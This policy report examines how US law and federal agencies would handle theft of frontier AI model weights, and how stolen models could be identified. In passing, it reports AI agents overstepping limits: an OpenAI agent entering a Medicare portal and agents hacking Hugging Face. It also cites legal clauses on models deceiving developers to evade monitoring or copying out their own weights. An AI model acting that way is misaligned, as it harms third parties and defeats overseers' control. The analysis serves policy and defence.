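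The injury condition delays the report until after the harm is done. A foreign service could copy the weights in March and use them in an attack the following year, and the developer would not have to tell the states anything in between. Even after the attack, the developer would have to report the theft only once it learned that its stolen model had played a part.

All three laws also require a developer to tell a suitable authority, which could be the FBI, within 24 hours of discovering that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft does not become a critical safety incident until it has injured someone, so on a literal reading the 24-hour rule covers only the risk of further injuries.

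Another clause covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", but the harm has to come from a model doing something specific, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. A person copying the weights would therefore not trigger it, even though the weights might well be worth more than $1 billion, the clause's threshold for damage to property, including intangible property. New York and Illinois also exclude any fall in the value of a company's shares.

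The clause on deception requires a report, even if no one is injured, when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model copied out its own weights by such means, the developer would probably have to tell the state, but it would not have to report a spy copying the same weights if no one was injured.

New York came closer to covering plain theft. The first version of its bill, published by the New York State Senate, listed "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights as a safety incident. The developer would have had to report such an incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no injury had occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that on 27 March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul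 signed an amendment that replaced that text and brought New York's definitions closer to California's.

State officials may forward a report to federal agencies, but none of the three laws requires them to, so it might never reach Washington. The laws apply only to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and developers rarely publish how many they use. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to meet this threshold in January 2026.

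The most useful provision for plain theft may be the requirement that large developers publish a safety framework and comply with it, although it does not mention theft. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. If a company wrote there that it would tell the FBI about stolen weights, that voluntary commitment would become enforceable, and breaking it would expose the company to a fine, which in New York and Illinois can reach $1 million for a first violation.

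Congress could remove these duties before anyone tests them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would override state AI laws. The European Union already asks for more than any American state. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, lists exfiltration of weights among the serious breaches to report, with an initial report due within five days. An American developer that followed the code could have to tell the EU about a theft that it had no duty to report to the US government.

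### Two delays at OpenAI

OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 that a hacker had broken into the company's internal messaging system earlier that year. They did not tell the FBI. The public learned of the intrusion from *The New York Times* on 4 July 2024. According to the newspaper, the executives saw no threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. It also reported that they kept the intrusion from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

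They may have been right about the hacker, but a company is badly placed to judge whether a foreign government was involved. The FBI and the intelligence agencies could have compared the intrusion with others that OpenAI had never heard of.

The other delay did not involve a theft of weights. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's own agents, a model that carries out computer tasks on its own, gained access to an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. Some of that time may have passed before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done, so reluctance to report may not explain the whole delay. The case is still relevant to how quickly a government can expect to hear from a leading developer when the affected system belongs to a government and the company can examine the agent's activity itself.

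### Whether voluntary reporting is enough

Developers already have several voluntary ways to share information. In January 2025 CISA published an AI playbook that explains what a company can report about an attack on an AI system and how the agency will handle the report. The playbook sets no deadline. Congress let the 2015 law that protects companies sharing threat data lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025. CISA's updated reporting form, which MeriTalk dates to 9 November 2026, asks about insider threats as well as hacking, but remains voluntary for private companies.

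The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The agreement is between companies, so a warning shared under it may not reach the government.

Recent efforts have focused mostly on distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information to detect it, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The government has agreed to share what it knows too, according to Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. A November 2026 report on Chinese models from the House Homeland Security Committee also recommended sharing threat information. These arrangements could carry news of a theft, but a company would have much more to lose by reporting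 one than by complaining that a rival had misused its service, because stolen weights suggest that its security failed.

The case for leaving reports to the developers has four premises:

1. The developer will usually know of a theft before the government does.
2. It will want to tell the government, because it has the most to lose and only the government can arrest a thief or act abroad.
3. Channels for telling the government already exist.
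4. A legal duty would add cost and caution without adding much information.

A legal duty to report would not help a developer that has not noticed the theft. It might even make matters worse, since a company that must report whatever it finds has some reason not to look too hard. Laws whose deadlines run from "reasonable belief" reduce this problem but do not remove it, because a company can also avoid forming a belief. Advocates of mandatory reporting therefore also need a requirement that developers keep logs and monitor access to the weights. A reporting deadline alone shortens only the time between noticing a theft and reporting it, which in Ding's case could have saved at most a few days out of 19 months.

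A developer has reason to tell the government about a theft, since the FBI acted within days in the Ding and Alfozan cases. But in both cases the company had a suspect whom police could arrest. After a state intrusion, a developer might have no suspect and no prospect of getting the weights back, and disclosure could frighten customers and investors. It might also fear the government's reaction, now that the Commerce Department has shown that it can order a model suspended within days. The 2023 intrusion is the clearest evidence that a developer can decide the FBI doesn't need to know something the FBI would want to know.

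Cost is a stronger objection to CIRCIA than to a rule about weights. Infosecurity Magazine quotes an estimate that CIRCIA would cover 316,000 organisations, many of which already report to other agencies. A rule limited to frontier weights would cover perhaps a dozen companies and could produce no reports in most years. The state laws require little more than a date and "a short and plain statement", and they exempt the reports from public-records requests. So small a duty seems worth its cost. But a weights-only rule would not have covered the 2023 intrusion, in which the hacker took no weights, so there is still an argument for a broader rule like CIRCIA.

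California's legislature reached a similar view about voluntary disclosure in general. It found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", according to the text in AGORA. It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory, but exempted thefts that injure nobody from the requirement.

### Representative Khanna's letters

On 30 September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district is in Silicon Valley, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and for details of their defences. According to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French translation, Khanna explained the request by saying that China could wipe out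 the American lead in AI with a single click if it stole an advanced model's weights. He also warned that a hostile non-state group could use them to endanger humanity.

The companies did not immediately comment to Reuters, and no reply is publicly known. They do not have to answer a letter from one member of Congress. But Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, and his party will control the House from January 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the new House keeps the committee, its chair could repeat the request as a subpoena.

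## Which federal agency would lead the response

The FBI would lead the investigation of almost any theft of model weights. No published rule assigns anyone the separate job of stopping the thief from using the stolen copy or passing it on.

### What a lead agency does

A lead agency coordinates the other agencies working on the same task but doesn't command them. Different agencies can lead different tasks in the same response.

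Jurisdiction is the legal power to act, and more than one agency often has it. Both the FBI and the Secret Service can investigate computer break-ins, for example, though the FBI has primary authority where espionage is involved. An agency can have expertise without jurisdiction. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems, knows a great deal about how foreign services break into networks, but it can't arrest anyone or search an office. A White House coordinator brings the agencies together and settles their disputes, but has no investigators.

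### How the 2016 directive divides the work

The main rules for cyber incidents come from the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), or PPD-41, which President Obama signed that July. It applies to incidents at private companies as well as government agencies. It defines a cyber incident broadly, as an event on or through a computer network that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, networks or the information on them. Copying weights from a developer's servers would qualify because it breaches the weights' confidentiality.

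The directive divides the federal response into three concurrent lines of effort. One of them, threat response, covers pursuing the attacker, which includes collecting evidence at the victim's site, establishing who was responsible, finding other victims and looking for ways to disrupt the attacker. The Justice Department leads threat response through the FBI and a joint task force that the FBI hosts. Obama chose Justice because major incidents often raise at least the possibility that a foreign state is involved.

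Asset response means helping the victim secure its systems. Responders give technical advice, help fix the weaknesses the attacker used, and look for other organisations with the same weaknesses. The Department of Homeland Security leads this work through an operations centre that is now part of CISA.

Intelligence support means putting together what the government knows about the attacker and finding the gaps. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, leads this work. President Obama assigned it to ODNI's Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced plans to fold the center's work into other parts of ODNI.

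The victim manages the effects on its own business, including dealings with customers, lawyers and the press. The government typically stays out of this when the victim is a private company. Federal responders also generally let the victim decide when to tell the public and other affected companies, unless a significant federal interest requires a statement. After a theft of weights, another developer could therefore go some time without knowing that the same intruder might be in its network.

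A developer can decline CISA's help but has to comply with an FBI search warrant. The two agencies might also disagree about when to shut out an intruder, with the FBI preferring to leave him connected for a few days to identify him, and CISA and the developer wanting to remove him immediately. Under PPD-41, responders have to balance the investigation against the victim's need to return to normal operations, but neither automatically takes priority.

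### The test for a significant incident

Agencies handle most incidents through their ordinary procedures. PPD-41 adds procedures for "significant" incidents, those likely to cause demonstrable harm to any of several national interests, including security, foreign relations, the economy and public safety. Because the test is likely harm, a theft can qualify before the thief uses the weights. A theft that gave a foreign intelligence service a frontier model would easily qualify, but one might not if the FBI caught the employee responsible at the airport with the only stolen copy.

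For a significant incident, the government can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The senior committees of the National Security Council can order one, as can the Cyber Response Group, a standing White House committee on cyber incidents. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) lists the Cyber Response Group's usual members, including the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and the Commerce, State and Defense departments. The government also forms a coordination group if any two of these members request one.

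The government must form a group if a significant incident affects a company whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. Homeland Security identifies these companies but does not publish their names. The 2013 executive order that set up this process required the department to leave out commercial information technology products and consumer services, so a chatbot's developer may not be on the list.

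A coordination group normally consists of the three lead agencies and whichever department is responsible for the victim's industry. Homeland Security is responsible for information technology, so after a theft from an AI developer, CISA would probably serve as both a lead agency and the industry's agency. The group can also bring in other agencies, foreign partners and private companies. It can't command any of them, because each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment unless the agency heads agree otherwise. The group dissolves when one agency can manage the rest of the response. The committee's chair then orders a review, and a report is due within 30 days.

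The government has used this arrangement several times. In December 2020, the FBI, CISA and ODNI announced a coordination group three days after SolarWinds disclosed a breach of its software, which Russian hackers had used to reach federal agencies. Officials formed another in 2021 over attacks on Microsoft's email servers and invited private companies to take part. A third, in 2024, dealt with Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. It is the nearest precedent for the state intrusion case, since a foreign service had copied valuable data from private networks.

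### Whether these rules are still in force

PPD-41 appears to still be in force. A presidential directive normally lasts until a president revokes or replaces it, and no president has publicly revoked this one. Officials in the first Trump administration and the Biden administration relied on it, and Congress used nearly the same definition of a significant incident in CIRCIA, the 2022 reporting law. But a president can classify a directive, so a secret replacement is possible.

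Parts of the directive are out of date. It makes the White House cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor" chair of the Cyber Response Group, but the first Trump administration abolished the coordinator's post in 2018. The group answers to the president through his homeland security adviser. In 2021 Congress created the post of National Cyber Director, whose legal duties include coordinating federal plans for responding to major cyberattacks. After a theft of weights, either the adviser or the director could reasonably claim the coordinator's role.

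The annex also required a National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which Homeland Security published in December 2016. The plan explains how the lines of effort work in practice and includes a severity scale from 0 to 5, on which incidents at level 3 or above count as significant. CISA published a draft revision in December 2024 and took comments until February 2025. The draft kept the same division of work, and no final version is publicly known.

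### When nobody breaks in

PPD-41 probably covers a case in which an employee copies weights he is allowed to use, because he has still compromised the confidentiality of information on a network, even without breaking in. It probably does not cover the theft of a backup drive from a parked car. The FBI could investigate either case, because its authority to do so does not come from PPD-41.

Title 28 of the US Code lets the Attorney General appoint officials to detect federal crimes, and Justice Department regulations make the FBI responsible for investigating every such crime that Congress has not assigned to another agency. The regulations also preserve a September 1939 directive in which President Franklin Roosevelt put the FBI in charge of investigating espionage and sabotage. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981 and amended in 2008, makes the FBI's director responsible for coordinating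 domestic counterintelligence, which is the work of discovering and countering what foreign intelligence services do.

This second mandate can let agents start investigating earlier. In an ordinary criminal case, they need some indication that a crime has happened or is about to happen. Under the Attorney General's 2008 guidelines, they can also open a case on information that indicates a threat to national security, such as foreign espionage. If they can show that an engineer is probably working for a foreign service, they can ask a special court for permission to monitor his communications, even if they cannot yet prove that he has copied any weights.

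Two FBI divisions would have grounds to investigate a theft of model weights. The Cyber Division investigates computer intrusions, including those by foreign states, while the Counterintelligence Division investigates spies, recruited employees and economic espionage. A single theft can easily fall under both. In 2018 prosecutors accused Chinese intelligence officers of using hackers and two employees of a French aerospace company to steal jet-engine technology. One of the employees had allegedly planted malware from a USB drive. A similar theft from OpenAI or Anthropic would probably go to the FBI's San Francisco office, which has both cyber and counterintelligence agents.

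The local US attorney would normally bring the case, but would need approval from senior Justice Department officials in Washington to charge economic espionage. A task force that Attorney General Todd Blanche created in a memo of 13 October 2026 adds another layer of coordination within the department. Its members include the FBI and the National Security Division. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, its six jobs include sorting out overlapping investigations and recommending enforcement priorities.

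The task force may ask prosecutors to notify it when they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reported that prosecutors can skip these notifications in an emergency, such as a risk of losing evidence. That exception would surely apply if an employee were about to board a plane with the weights.

### What the June 2026 directives assign

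President Trump signed two directives on AI security in June 2026. The first was Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Three days later he signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). In both documents, "Secretary of War" means the head of the Pentagon.

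| Agency | Executive Order 14409 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to be "covered frontier models"; helps to run tests and design a voluntary framework for developers | Helps willing companies to secure their models |
| Director of National Intelligence | No task | Helps willing companies to secure their models; gives priority to intelligence on threatening foreign AI |
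| Treasury | Forms a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities; helps to design the framework | Has a supporting part in a strategy on AI risk |
| Justice | Gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | No task |
| CISA | Strengthens the defences of civilian agencies; helps with the clearinghouse and the framework | No task of its own, though Homeland Security has a supporting part in two projects |
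| Commerce | Advises on the tests and the framework through its standards institute | No task |

Neither text names an agency to respond to stolen weights. The executive order mentions theft only in its statement of policy, which commits the government to protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observed that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Most of the order's specific tasks concern attacks. For instance, the instruction to the Attorney General covers a thief who uses an AI agent to break into a developer's network, but not one who bribes an engineer.

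NSPM-11 comes closer. Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with companies that want help securing the most advanced models. The help can include intelligence about threats, vetting of staff, mock attacks and technical support like that given to defence contractors. These are mostly ways to prevent a theft. A company with such a partnership would at least have contacts at the NSA after a theft, but the memorandum gives the NSA no particular duty at that point.

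NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response" to include recovering from "data loss or spillage", which could easily cover stolen weights. The term appears nowhere else in the public text. Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days, and the annex may use the term to assign responsibility for the response. The framework for developers could include further arrangements, but Conner (2026) noted on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* that the administration had not yet released it publicly.

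### What the Super Intelligence Force may do

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The name follows the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reported that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

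Clayton has three vice chairs: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's head of research and the director of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group has 120 days to write a report for the president, due in February 2027.

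Most of its known tasks are to study and recommend. Under its charter, it will reportedly consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches. It will also consider how the government could respond better to incidents with its existing powers, according to STL.News. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* quotes Clayton's remit as making "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", meaning threats from people who use AI or from AI itself. A thief who used a stolen model to attack a power company would clearly pose such a threat, but it is less clear that the plans would cover the theft itself.

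Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported on 16 October that the group had also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". None of its reported tasks includes running an investigation or directing other agencies in an emergency, though the White House released few details when it announced the group.

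Clayton would probably have a large part in the response whatever the charter provides. He already runs the office that leads intelligence support under PPD-41, and he has the president's backing on AI. A developer's chief executive might well call him before calling the FBI. In that case, PPD-41 would require his office, as the first agency to learn of the incident, to quickly tell the others.

### Who would lead in each of the three thefts

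| | Pursuing the thief | Securing the developer | Dealing with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider case | FBI, mainly counterintelligence agents | The developer, with CISA's help if it wants it | FBI, by search and seizure |
| State intrusion case | FBI, mainly cyber agents, with intelligence support from ODNI | CISA, perhaps alongside the NSA | No designated lead |
| Public leak case | FBI, mainly cyber agents | CISA | No designated lead |

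Theft by an insider is the simplest case, because the FBI can pursue the thief and perhaps recover the weights in the same operation. The government probably wouldn't need a coordination group, and it isn't publicly known to have formed one in the cases of Linwei Ding at Google or Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI.

If a foreign state hacked the developer, the White House would almost certainly want a coordination group. The FBI could identify and charge the hackers while CISA helped the developer shut them out. The NSA might offer similar help under NSPM-11, and the public rules don't settle whether the NSA or CISA would be in charge. Agencies are supposed to coordinate their dealings with companies, but only "when practicable".

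The stolen copy would be on a foreign server. Threat response under PPD-41 includes finding ways to disrupt the attacker, which the FBI could read as covering the stolen weights. But the military and the CIA have most of the means to act secretly abroad, the Commerce Department controls exports, and the State Department deals with allies. The FBI can't direct any of them. The National Security Council would choose among their options, or the president would if its members disagreed.

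After a public leak, the FBI would look for the criminals and CISA would help the developer fix the weakness that allowed the theft. Someone would also need to ask websites around the world to remove the file, but no agency has that task. Hospitals, banks and power companies would need help preparing for attackers who now had the model. CISA could claim that job because asset response includes assessing the wider risks of an incident. The Treasury could also claim it because its new clearinghouse coordinates the repair of software vulnerabilities, which is much of what potential victims would need.

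The lead agency could change again if the thief took the weights from a government network. NSPM-11 provides for exchanges through which national security agencies share models, so government machines may hold some copies. Under the annex to PPD-41, the Secretary of Defense manages both threat and asset response on the Pentagon's network, and the Director of National Intelligence does so on the intelligence agencies' networks.

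### The Hugging Face breach and the lack of rehearsal

The government had a partial test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. The breach fits PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident, but none of the three lines of effort was designed for an attack by an American company's software.

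The most visible federal reaction came from outside the PPD-41 structure. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so it was not simply a response to the breach. Senator Josh Hawley also opened an investigation of the breach in September, according to Axios. No coordination group is publicly known, but the FBI and CISA may have worked on the case without announcing it, so it is hard to judge from public information how well the PPD-41 structure worked.

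Federal agencies must practise PPD-41 in regular exercises, but no public exercise is known to have covered the theft of a frontier model's weights. CISA ran two exercises on AI security in 2024 with companies and other agencies. It described the first as a response to an incident involving an AI system, and the second dealt with an AI system in the financial sector. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which Chinese spies steal an American company's model, has run games in which players take the parts of governments and companies. These may help officials think about a theft, but they do not test whether the right people at the FBI, CISA or Commerce could be reached during one.

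NSA (2026) announced in October that it had joined CISA and the Commerce Department's AI centre in publishing practices for managing AI incidents. The guidance is for organisations that experience an incident, and it does not specify which of the three agencies, if any, would lead the response to a theft of model weights.

### Whether the president should name a lead in advance

The first argument for naming a lead agency before any theft is speed. A thief can copy the weights in minutes, so the government could lose its chance to stop the copying if it spends a day deciding who is in charge. This argument is most convincing in the insider case, where the FBI might still find the only copy, but the FBI already leads there. In the other two cases, the copy is abroad or online before the government begins to organise, so the need for speed alone doesn't make a new lead necessary.

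The second premise is that an effective response needs powers held by different agencies. This is hard to dispute, since no single agency can arrest a suspect, restrict exports and disable a foreign server. The third premise is that the present rules don't assign responsibility for the stolen copy. The published texts support this, although the classified annex to NSPM-11 might not.

The last premise is that agencies without an assigned leader will duplicate one another's work or leave the hardest job undone. The evidence for this is weaker, because agencies often cooperate informally. But the Treasury and CISA already have overlapping roles, and could give a developer conflicting advice. If all four premises hold, the president should decide now which agency would lead the response to a theft.

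Defenders of the 2016 structure can argue that it already does most of this. Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, presented PPD-41 as the answer to a question she often heard from companies: "who do I call for help?" (MeriTalk). The structure covers kinds of theft that nobody has foreseen, because the coordination group can bring in whichever agencies the facts require. It also worked quickly in 2020. A lead agency named in advance might be the wrong one, since a developer often can't tell at first whether an employee or a foreign service took the weights. Another body might also add to the confusion.

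This reply is convincing for the investigation. The FBI should be contacted first, and a special rule for weights would add little. The reply is much less convincing for dealing with the stolen copy. A coordination group can bring Commerce, the Pentagon and the FBI together, but it can't make any of them act, and its three standing leads are there for other purposes. Somebody with the president's authority would have to choose between, for example, an operation against a foreign server and keeping quiet to protect an intelligence source. The homeland security adviser, the National Cyber Director and Clayton could each expect to be that person. Naming one of them would cost almost nothing and require no new agency.

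Most published proposals would strengthen an agency or create a centre for sharing information. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that calls for making AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. This would give developers a regular federal partner and make a coordination group easier to justify. But CISA may not be strong enough for the role. It has no power to pursue a thief, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reported that the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials.

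*After Mythos*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes making ODNI the central point for information about AI risks. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, also argues for a centre that would combine information about AI threats. Either could help the government notice that the same intruder had breached two developers. But deciding what to do about a stolen model is a different job from collecting information, and ODNI has no police powers and mostly coordinates other agencies' work.

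Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*, ask for clear accountability in federal leadership on AI, with an emphasis on protecting critical infrastructure from autonomous systems. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published in Just Security on 30 November, argue that Washington must treat the leading developers' security as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to the companies as a business decision.

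If Feldman and his co-authors are right, some federal agency should be responsible for the weights before a theft as well as after one. No agency currently is. The NSA and its partners under NSPM-11 can help only willing companies, and CISA mostly waits to be asked. The objection is that government responsibility tends to bring government control, which the administration has resisted. Executive Order 14409 expressly rules out using its framework for developers to create a mandatory licence for new models. But the president could put an official in charge of responding to a theft without requiring licences, since that would bind his own agencies and not the developers.

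## How the intelligence agencies would identify the thief

The government needs to know who stole the weights before it can arrest or sanction them. Attribution means establishing who carried out a theft and on whose behalf, with a stated degree of confidence. American agencies have done this for many computer break-ins, usually within weeks or months. After a theft of model weights, they would have some of the same evidence, plus an unusual extra source, the stolen model itself.

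### The machine, the person and the sponsor

Herbert Lin, a specialist in cyber policy at Stanford, pointed out in 2016 that people use the word attribution for three findings. Investigators may identify the machine that took the data, the person or group who operated it, or the sponsor who ordered the operation. One finding doesn't necessarily lead to the others. Agents might trace stolen weights to a rented server in Singapore without learning who rented it. Or they might learn from an intercepted call that a Chinese ministry has the model, but not who copied it.

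In Linwei Ding's case, prosecutors proved who took Google's files but failed to prove that he meant to benefit the Chinese government when he took them. A government's involvement can also vary, from ordering the theft to buying the weights afterwards to merely knowing about the theft. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a private group's act generally counts as the state's if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, but not if the state merely knew about the act.

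### How sure the government has to be

American intelligence analysts follow a 2015 directive that ties words to probabilities. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95 per cent, and "almost certainly" 95 to 99 per cent. Analysts also state their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on how good their sources are and how well those sources agree. Confidence is separate from likelihood, so an analyst who had heard from a single untested informant that a Chinese agency took the weights might call it likely but have low confidence in that judgement. A high-confidence judgement usually rests on several good sources but can still be wrong.

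The president needs no minimum level of certainty to act on an intelligence judgement. There is no legal standard for a public accusation either, but a government's allies may not support it if it accuses another government without convincing evidence.

Criminal cases have fixed standards of proof. To get a search or arrest warrant, agents need probable cause, which is a reasonable basis for believing that someone committed a crime. To convict, a jury must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant can challenge the evidence. The government could therefore be sure enough of who stole the weights to expel a diplomat but have no evidence it could show to a jury.

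Companies make attributions too, but the directive doesn't bind them. Anthropic said it had detected an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations in September 2025, and assessed "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind it. "High confidence" may not mean the same thing there as it would in an intelligence report.

### Evidence that only the government holds

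The developer and any security firm it hires would hold most of the traces of the intrusion, including login records, malicious software and the addresses of the machines that received the data. Analysts would compare these with traces from earlier operations, because hackers often reuse their tools and servers and tend to work office hours in their own time zone. The FBI can also order an American hosting company to hand over a customer's records.

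Such traces identify machines and groups more reliably than they identify sponsors, and a careful thief can fake the traces. In 2018 Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware they had disguised to look North Korean.

Intercepted communications and human sources provide the best evidence about who sponsored a theft, because orders and payments leave no trace on the victim's network. Only governments can lawfully collect most of this evidence. The Dutch press reported in January 2018 that Dutch intelligence had broken into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and watched its members through a security camera in their building.

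Evidence like that is very convincing, but making it public can expose the source, just as warning a developer can. The hackers would replace the camera, and an informant could be killed. Secret evidence is also hard to use in court. Under a 1980 law, a judge may let prosecutors substitute an unclassified summary, but if the defence needs the original, prosecutors may have to disclose it or have the charge dismissed.

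The government would have intercepted communications and the developer would have its own logs, so neither could reconstruct the whole theft alone. A developer already in a partnership with the NSA under NSPM-11 could probably compare evidence with the agency more quickly.

### How a developer could recognise its own model

Suppose a foreign company releases a chatbot whose answers closely resemble Claude's. The company may be running stolen weights, it may have distilled Claude (trained its own model on Claude's answers), or it may have trained a similar model independently. The similarity alone doesn't show which. In December 2024, users noticed that V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, often called itself ChatGPT. Distillation could explain that, but so could the many ChatGPT conversations on the open web, which may have been in V3's training data.

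A developer would look for a fingerprint in the suspect model's weights or answers. The strongest tests compare the weights directly. Two models that start training from different random numbers end up with weights that don't correspond, even if they learned from the same text. A copy's weights still correspond to the original's after a good deal of further training.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Sally Zhu, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a statistical test. The units inside a layer of a model can be reordered without changing its answers, so an independent model should match the original no better in its actual order than in a shuffled one. The researchers shuffled the order many times and counted how often the shuffled version matched as well as the real one. They ran tests of this kind on 210 pairs drawn from 21 open-weight models and correctly identified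 every related pair.

A thief could defeat that version by shuffling the units, so another version matches the activity inside the two models. It worked even when individual layers had been retrained from scratch.

Both versions need the suspect model's weights. The developer would have them if the thief posted them online, and the FBI might find them on a seized drive. A company that offered the stolen model only through a chat window would be unlikely to share the weights, so the developer would have to rely on the model's answers.

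One way to recognize a stolen model is to plant a fingerprint before the theft, by training the model to give a particular unusual answer to a secret question. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Anshul Nasery, Jonathan Hayase and colleagues planted 24,576 of these fingerprints in a model with 8 billion parameters without making it noticeably worse, and reported that they persisted through ordinary further training.

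Having many fingerprints also reduces the risk of a false match. If an unrelated model had an independent 1 in 100 chance of giving each of ten secret answers, its chance of giving all ten would be 1 in 10^20. A distilled model would probably not give them either, because the company that distilled it would never have asked the secret questions.

These results assume that the thief isn't trying to remove the fingerprints. Nasery and colleagues' *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) shows that a dishonest host can get past ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful. For example, the host can refuse odd-looking questions or slightly alter answers that the model gives with suspiciously high confidence. It isn't publicly known whether the leading American developers plant fingerprints.

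*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi et al., 2025) proposes a test that doesn't require the developer to plant anything in the model beforehand. A model remembers text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. If the developer shuffled its training text, only a model descended from that training run should remember the text in a pattern that matches the order. The researchers tested more than 40 retrained versions of open models. In all but six, the chance that an unrelated model would match the order as well was at most about one in 100 million.

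The largest model tested, however, had 12 billion parameters, while the biggest open-weight models have more than a trillion. The test also requires the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to pieces of text, and a company that wanted to hide a theft could stop publishing them.

Methods that need only a few questions are useful for deciding which products to investigate. LLMmap, which Dario Pasquini and colleagues presented in 2025, uses as few as eight questions to tell 42 versions of known models apart, with over 95 per cent accuracy. That is not accurate enough for an accusation. If the method wrongly flagged 5 per cent of unrelated products, a developer that checked 1,000 of them would wrongly suspect about 50.

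The table compares what a developer could expect to find under each explanation. The entries for distilled models are partly inferred from how the tests work.

| Feature of the suspect model | Copied weights | Distilled model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights line up with the developer's | Yes, even after much retraining | No | No |
| Gives the planted secret answers | Yes, unless the host blocks them | Probably not | No |
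| Memory reflects the order of the developer's training text | Usually | Probably not | No |
| Shares the original's style and mistakes | Yes | Often | Sometimes |

A public dispute over open-weight models gives an idea of how an accusation might go. In June 2024 a Chinese team showed that Llama3-V, released by a group that included Stanford students, was a copy of the team's own MiniCPM model. Llama3-V made the same mistakes as MiniCPM, and it could read ancient Chinese characters from bamboo slips that the team had scanned for training and never published. Two of the students apologised and withdrew the model.

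The other dispute was never settled. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen. The group compared how widely the weights vary in each layer of the two models and found a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied the claim, and critics objected that the method also gave high scores to models with no known connection. HonestAGI's method had no known false-positive rate, which a court would need.

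A determined thief can evade all the tests in the table's first three rows by distilling the stolen model in private and releasing only the new model, which has its own weights. The developer could then show at most that someone had trained on its model's answers, which thousands of customers are able to do.

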